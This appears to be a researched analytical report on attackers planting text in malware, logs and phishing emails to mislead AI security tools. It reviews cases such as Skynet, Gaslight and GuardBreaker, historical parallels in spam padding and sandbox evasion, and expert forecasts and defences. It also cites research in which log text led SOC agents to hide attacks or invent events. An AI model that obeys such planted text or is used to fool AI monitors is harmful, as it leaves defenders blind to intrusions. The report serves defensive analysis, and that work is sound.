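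The trick became common about seven years after the first research on these filters and within three years of the filters becoming popular. The second figure is probably the better measure of how quickly spammers responded, because they had little to gain from defeating a filter that hardly anyone used.

Calton Pu and Steve Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) tracked spam month by month from January 2003 to January 2006. Some ways of disguising a message nearly died out, while others persisted throughout. Neither study gives the share of all spam that contained padding, so the history shows roughly when spammers adopted it but not how its use grew or shrank. Padding never quite disappeared, and the hidden romance novel and newsletter that Sublime Security found in phishing emails in 2026 look much like it.

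### Malware that checks where it is running

A sandbox is an isolated computer on which a defender runs a suspicious file to see what it does. Sandboxes usually run in virtual machines, so malware authors add checks for signs of one, and the program does nothing harmful if it finds any. Like planted text, these checks target the defender's analysis and are easy to copy from one program to another.

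Malware authors were already using checks for virtual machines and debuggers in 2008, when Xu Chen and colleagues published *Towards an Understanding of Anti-virtualization and Anti-debugging Behavior in Modern Malware*. Only a few per cent of their samples behaved less maliciously in a virtual machine, but about 40% did so under a debugger, a tool that lets an analyst step through a program.

*A Systematical and Longitudinal Study of Evasive Behaviors in Windows Malware* (2022), by Nicola Galloro and colleagues, covers the longest period. They searched 45,375 malware samples from 2010 to 2019 for 92 techniques for detecting analysis tools. The prevalence of evasive samples rose by only about 12% over the decade, while the particular techniques changed a lot. Evasion seems to have spread before 2010, with malware writers then changing their techniques to keep up with defenders' tools. These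 results can't be combined with the 2008 figures into a single trend, because Chen and colleagues measured changes in behaviour, while Galloro and colleagues looked for the techniques themselves.

Checking for virtual machines also has a drawback that grows over time. As companies moved their own servers onto virtual machines, malware that wouldn't run on one missed real victims. Planted text doesn't have this problem because it doesn't change what the program does, but it can be more incriminating. Galloro and colleagues found that legitimate programs use some of the techniques they studied, for instance to prevent copying, while a false report to an AI analyst has far fewer innocent explanations. Intruders can combine the two methods, and UAC-0099 has used both.

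### Which history fits planted text

Spam padding is the closest match to attacks on defensive language models in the effort and skill required. In both cases, the attacker writes ordinary words, needs no access to the model and can reuse the result. The two differ much more in the number of defenders affected.

| | Calculated attacks | Spam padding | Sandbox checks | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
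| Skill needed | High | Low | Low, if copied | Low, if copied |
| Feedback on success | Usually none | Often, through a test account | Yes, on one's own sandbox | Good for email, poor for logs |
| Defenders it can affect | Few, if tailored | Most mailboxes with learned filters | Most who use sandboxes | Only those whose model reads it |
| Risk of giving the attacker away | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High if defenders search for it |

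If 90% of mailboxes have a learned filter that reads every message, padding could help with 90% of a spammer's messages. If 10% of SOCs have a language model and it reads an intruder's note half the time, the note could help in 5% of intrusions. Even if both tricks work equally well once they are read, padding helps 18 times as often. If a third of SOCs had a model, the ratio would fall to about 5.4.

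These ratios still rest on the assumption that the model's verdict matters as much as the spam filter's did. A spam filter usually decided alone whether anyone saw a message. In most SOCs, a language model advises an analyst, and other rules can catch the same intrusion. The history of spam becomes a better guide as more defenders let a model close alerts or release files without review. Until then, the work-averse attacker from the economic models can easily pad a file with harmless code instead, which was more effective than comments against the language models in Cloudflare's tests.

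The timing so far doesn't clearly favour either history. Skynet appeared in June 2025, about two and a half years after ChatGPT made language models popular, and the Hades attackers used planted text in a real campaign a year later. Spammers adopted padding at a similar pace, but padding was common by 2005, while few cases of planted text are known so far. Intruders have adapted early if the time is measured from when SOCs began to rely on language models, which many still don't.

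The right comparison also depends on where the attacker's text goes. Phishers who face an email filter are in nearly the same position as the spammers of 2003. They send large mailings, have test accounts and face a filter that often decides alone, so they are likely to adapt first and most widely. Malware authors are more like the earlier authors who added sandbox checks. They can copy a comment from someone else's program and keep it as a precaution, but they rarely find out whether it helped. Sandbox checks became routine under the same conditions, although the Sophos testing lab shows that at least one well-equipped operator still put his effort into ordinary evasion.

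The network detectors are the better precedent for notes in logs. The intruder is writing to a system that he can't see and that may not exist, and he can often avoid it by using stolen accounts or unmonitored devices. Adding a sentence takes little effort, so some attempts are still likely. The practice would probably spread through shared tools, as sandbox checks did, because few intruders would learn enough from their own results to adopt it on their own.

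## Expert judgement: overhyped or underestimated

Since 2025, experts have mostly said either that attackers will plant more text for defensive models to read or that such text seldom works, and both claims could be true. Few experts give a number or a deadline, and most work for companies that sell security products. Government agencies have nothing to sell, but they have said little about defensive models in particular.

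### Agencies, independent researchers and incident responders

The UK's NCSC warned about prompt injection in December 2025. TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* attributes the warning to David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* quotes the agency's view that "there's a good chance" nobody will ever eliminate such attacks.

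The NCSC's judgement is about the models' weakness, and even a permanent weakness can attract few attackers if they have easier ways in. The NCSC also seems to have been thinking of systems other than defensive models. According to IT Brief UK's *NCSC warns AI prompt injection could drive huge UK data breaches* (2025), it feared major data breaches, which are mainly a danger with models that handle private records.

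France's national cyber agency, ANSSI, reviewed the threats to generative AI two months later. *L'IA générative face aux attaques informatiques* (2026) covers corrupted training data, malicious models, poisoned software packages and leaks through employees' accounts. ANSSI adds that an attacker could inject false information during a query to change the model's answer. That describes planted text in general terms. ANSSI doesn't apply the idea to defenders' models, even though Check Point had described Skynet eight months earlier. The agency may have thought the threat minor or not considered it. Its review also came out before the Hades, Gaslight and GuardBreaker cases.

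In June 2026, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who does not sell malware scanners, quoted Socket's analysis of planted text on his blog, Schneier on Security, and added no forecast of his own. Both sides could cite the passage, in which Socket denies that the text is a magical bypass but calls it a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems". Wüest (2025) was similarly balanced in slides for a security conference. He marked Skynet's override as a failure but added that proofs of concept can work.

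Sophos, whose analysts investigate thousands of incidents a year, described the evidence of entirely new attack types in 2026 as "limited rather than absent". Its list of attacks on AI includes poisoned models, fake AI software and adversarial examples, but has no separate entry for text that misleads a defender's model.

Yet Sophos has also built a scanner that looks for injected instructions in outside material before a model reads it, so it presumably considers the threat real. But the scanner can protect any model that reads untrusted text, so it isn't evidence that Sophos expects intruders to target SOCs in particular.

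### The case that the threat is overhyped

*Separating AI Hype from Reality for Defenders and Adversaries*, an article by Davis on Splunk's website, seems to support this view, but it concerns malware, not text that misleads a defender's model. Davis explains why "novel AI attacks are unlikely", meaning malware that a language model writes or rewrites as it runs. Davis argues that attackers need code that behaves the same way every time, and that language models don't produce it.

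Davis's main worry would help the other side. Defenders may treat a model's output as established fact, and junior analysts are much less likely to question a well-written answer.

The better argument for "overhyped" begins with how little intruders need planted text. Help Net Security's *Fake IT help desk callers got by on little more than names* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, callers posing as IT help-desk staff talked employees at several organisations into opening remote-access sessions. Aliza Johnson of Cisco Talos said there was no clear evidence that the callers had researched their victims beyond names and contact details. In one case, the victim rang a fake support number from a browser pop-up.

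A phone call gets an intruder in, but it doesn't hide what he does next. In one of these sessions, which ended in ransomware, software already on the network ran PowerShell commands that downloaded an installer. A model that reads EDR records might have seen those commands, and the intruders could have added text to influence it with almost no effort. They brought an unusually large number of flawed drivers for disabling EDR, possibly as backups, so some crews evidently like to have several methods in reserve. But a crew that can switch EDR off has less reason to try to influence a model that reads its alerts.

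Erratic results are another reason for doubt. Fetterman, writing for Cisco Talos in October 2026, called planted text cheap to add but "inconsistently impactful", since even the best techniques failed in about two-thirds of test runs. Davis's point about repeatability could apply here too, because criminals prefer tools that work every time. (Splunk belongs to Cisco, and Davis's article describes Fetterman as a Splunk strategist, so the two aren't independent voices.)

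However, unreliability matters less for a note than for a malicious program, because the attack fails if the program does. A note that fails leaves the attacker no worse off unless it exposes him. Luke Wescott of Sublime Security, which sells email filtering, told IT Brew in 2026 that he hadn't seen hidden text work in phishing emails but could imagine a situation in which it would.

Sceptics can also argue that few models decide anything alone. Sophos cites a Splunk survey in which 40% of chief information security officers used generative AI in their security work and only 6% had actively deployed AI agents. Tom Gould of the consulting firm West Monroe told IT Brew that AI "shouldn't be the only thing deciding whether something is safe", and Wescott advises companies to treat a language model as one layer among several. ITmedia reports that ESET also opposes letting one model alone decide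 whether code is safe. Experts would have less reason to give this advice, though, if every company already followed it.

Those who think the threat is underestimated reply that models are gaining authority. In the same Splunk survey, another 39% were exploring AI agents. Sophos thinks the models are already capable enough and that organisations' lack of readiness is holding them back. If so, the models' authority could grow quickly once organisations feel ready.

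A researcher at the security company LevelBlue thinks the danger is already here. *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* reports that text in logs could make agents change the details of an attack, hide the attack, or invent events as a distraction. The researcher describes the work as "a little bit of research" one afternoon, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are. Companies can also limit the damage in advance. According to SecurityBrief UK, the NCSC advises developers to give a model so little authority that misleading it achieves little, and to keep testing it with realistic hostile prompts.

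### Whether planted text is always detectable

Fetterman makes the most reassuring claim, that planted text "must always be plaintext and therefore is always detectable". Good evidence supports the weaker claim that such text can be detected. Talos found its samples by searching for it, and Check Point reports that its own analysis system flagged Skynet's override as an attempted prompt injection.

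The first half of the claim depends partly on definition, because Talos counts only malware that contains natural-language instructions. An intruder can also target a model without writing any. Elastic (2026) spent a week using AI to develop ways of disguising code so that Claude Opus 4.6 would struggle to analyse it, and several worked. Disguised code falls outside Talos's category, so Elastic's result doesn't refute Fetterman, but searching for suspicious sentences wouldn't find such code.

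Even a written instruction needs to be readable only when the model acts on it. *Grok fooled into stealing user chat, location data, and more* (Arntz, August 2026) reported that two chatbots had accepted instructions that were encrypted when they arrived. Both were general assistants, and a malware scanner may work quite differently, but the report still casts doubt on the word "always".

The larger problem with the second half is that defenders can miss text even when it is readable. A cover story about a scheduled backup looks like thousands of honest comments about scheduled backups, and a defender can't search for false comments without knowing what is true.

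False alarms make the search even harder. Sophos says they matter particularly in security because the data is full of security language, such as incident reports and malware descriptions. The slower screening layer that Koutidis and colleagues tested wrongly blocked one ordinary entry in 1,000. If a SOC used it to check a million log lines a day, ten of which contained planted text, it would get about nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real. For most alarms to be real, the layer could wrongly flag no more than about one ordinary line in 100,000. Sophos reports a low false-alarm rate in early tests of its own scanner but doesn't give the figure.

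Files are easier to search because few harmless programs contain a message to an AI malware analyst. Fetterman's claim is therefore strongest for copied overrides in files, which make up most of what Talos collected, and weakest for plausible lies in logs.

A researcher may detect a sentence in a public repository a year after it misled a company's scanner. That is too late to help the company, but the detection can still deter an intruder who wants to reuse his tools.

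### The case that the threat is underestimated

Planting text takes almost no effort, and criminals are getting more practice at writing for models. Sophos reports that criminal forums now have channels where members share prompts and ways around models' safety rules. A known recruiter there has looked for a prompt engineer. Most of these people want a model's help with their work, but persuading a model to assist with an attack probably takes similar skills to persuading it to overlook one.

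Malicious prompts are easy to write, but they may also be easy to defeat. Sophos has developed a method called salting, which slightly changes how each copy of a model behaves so that a prompt perfected against one copy won't work on the others. This would weaken the advantage intruders get when many targets use the same model. However, salting targets prompts that break a model's safety rules, and may do less against a believable cover story. Sophos also found forum members who dismissed AI entirely and recommended relying on human skill, so interest in prompts isn't universal.

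The next argument concerns state-linked groups. In its June 2026 description of the North Korea-aligned Gaslight malware, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, SentinelLABS said that "defenders should expect more samples". In August, after the GuardBreaker discovery, ESET's Juraj Janosik told Help Net Security that attackers would adapt to AI in security work as they had to every other defensive technology of the past four decades.

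Both companies benefit from this message. SentinelOne, which owns SentinelLABS, sells endpoint protection. ESET sells products that combine several kinds of detection, so it gains if customers distrust a scanner that relies on a language model alone. It also sells a monitoring service of the kind it recommends to companies without a round-the-clock security team. The histories of spam and sandbox evasion still support Janosik, though they also show that adaptation can take years. Two state-linked groups are good evidence that the idea has reached capable intruders, but not that it has helped them.

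The hardest argument to assess is that successful attempts go unseen. Sophos similarly argues that attackers' own use of AI often does not show up in telemetry and is therefore probably more extensive than any vendor can prove.

Sceptics can reply that hidden successes are compatible with any number of reports, including none. The possibility of hidden successes is therefore a good reason to distrust a very low estimate, but it can't support a high one.

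### How earlier predictions turned out

| Who and when | Prediction | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2020 | By 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models | A search of AI failure reports in August 2022 found very few such cases | Apparently far too high |
| Check Point, June 2025 | Attempts would get "better and more polished" | Some became more elaborate, others stayed crude | Half right |
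| Check Point, June 2025 | Such tactics would increase, as sandbox evasion had | More cases, including some in real attacks | Probably right |
| Oliver Rochford, January 2026 | The first attacks designed to mislead an AI SOC agent would come in 2026 | Attempts against file scanners, but no public case against an agent that reads alerts | Not yet |
| SentinelLABS, June 2026 | More samples would exploit AI-assisted analysis | ESET found GuardBreaker within three months | Right, but easy |

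Whether Check Point's first prediction came true depends on what "better" means. Gaslight's text was more elaborate than Skynet's, while the GuardBreaker comment was simpler. If "better" means more effective, nobody outside the groups concerned can tell, because no one has reported an effect from any of the three. Check Point also predicted that every security provider would soon face the problem. Several have since reported cases, but "every" and "soon" are too vague to score.

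Rochford, a former Gartner analyst, made his prediction in a webinar with Augusto Barros, a product manager at Prophet Security, which sells an AI platform for SOCs. In *Hype Check*, Barros (2026) reports that Rochford expected the first attacks built to mislead an AI SOC agent or make it hallucinate. The prediction was already out of date if any model that helps a security team counts as such an agent, since Skynet had appeared the previous June, but no public case fits the prediction if the agent has to be one that investigates alerts. The page's summary later attributes the prediction to "experts" in general.

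SentinelLABS could hardly have been wrong. Talos found nine copies of the FRUITSHELL comment in 15 months, or 0.6 a month. If copying had simply continued at that pace, with each copy independent of the others, the chance of at least one new sample within three months would have been

1 − e^(−0.6 × 3) = 83%

The prediction would therefore probably have come true even if intruders had shown no new interest in defensive models. ESET wrote in September 2026 that such attempts had been "only a matter of time", but it had already found one by then, so it was not making a forecast.

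Gartner's forecast was the easiest to prove wrong because it included a number and a date. It covered a different group of attacks, but it is still a useful warning about predicting what attackers will do from what researchers have shown is possible.

### Different targets, different events

Many of these experts are answering different questions. Fetterman says planted text in malware often fails, and SentinelLABS says more of it is coming. These claims don't conflict, because intruders can make more attempts even if most fail. Wescott is talking about email, where a sender may try thousands of times, while Rochford's prediction is about agents in a SOC.

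Ratings can cause similar confusion. Recorded Future grades malware by how far its makers have adopted AI, and it puts one sample containing text meant to get past model-based analysis at the "Adopting" level, near the bottom of the scale. That grade reflects the developer's awareness of language models, not how often intruders use such text or how well it works.

Other disagreements are about facts. Rochford compared AI in security to early gunpowder, which for 150 years was as likely to blow up its user as the target. Barros, who has a product to sell, replied that defenders already understand fairly well how to use AI safely. They disagree about how often deployed products go wrong, and neither offered a measurement. Similarly, people who expect hidden successes disagree with sceptics about how many wrong verdicts go unchecked.

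The most important factual disagreement is about the remedy. Fetterman wants developers to build tools that always treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. The NCSC doubts that a language model can ever fully separate the two, so a developer may have to limit what the model can do instead. Even perfect separation wouldn't stop a cover story, which works because the model accepts it as evidence.
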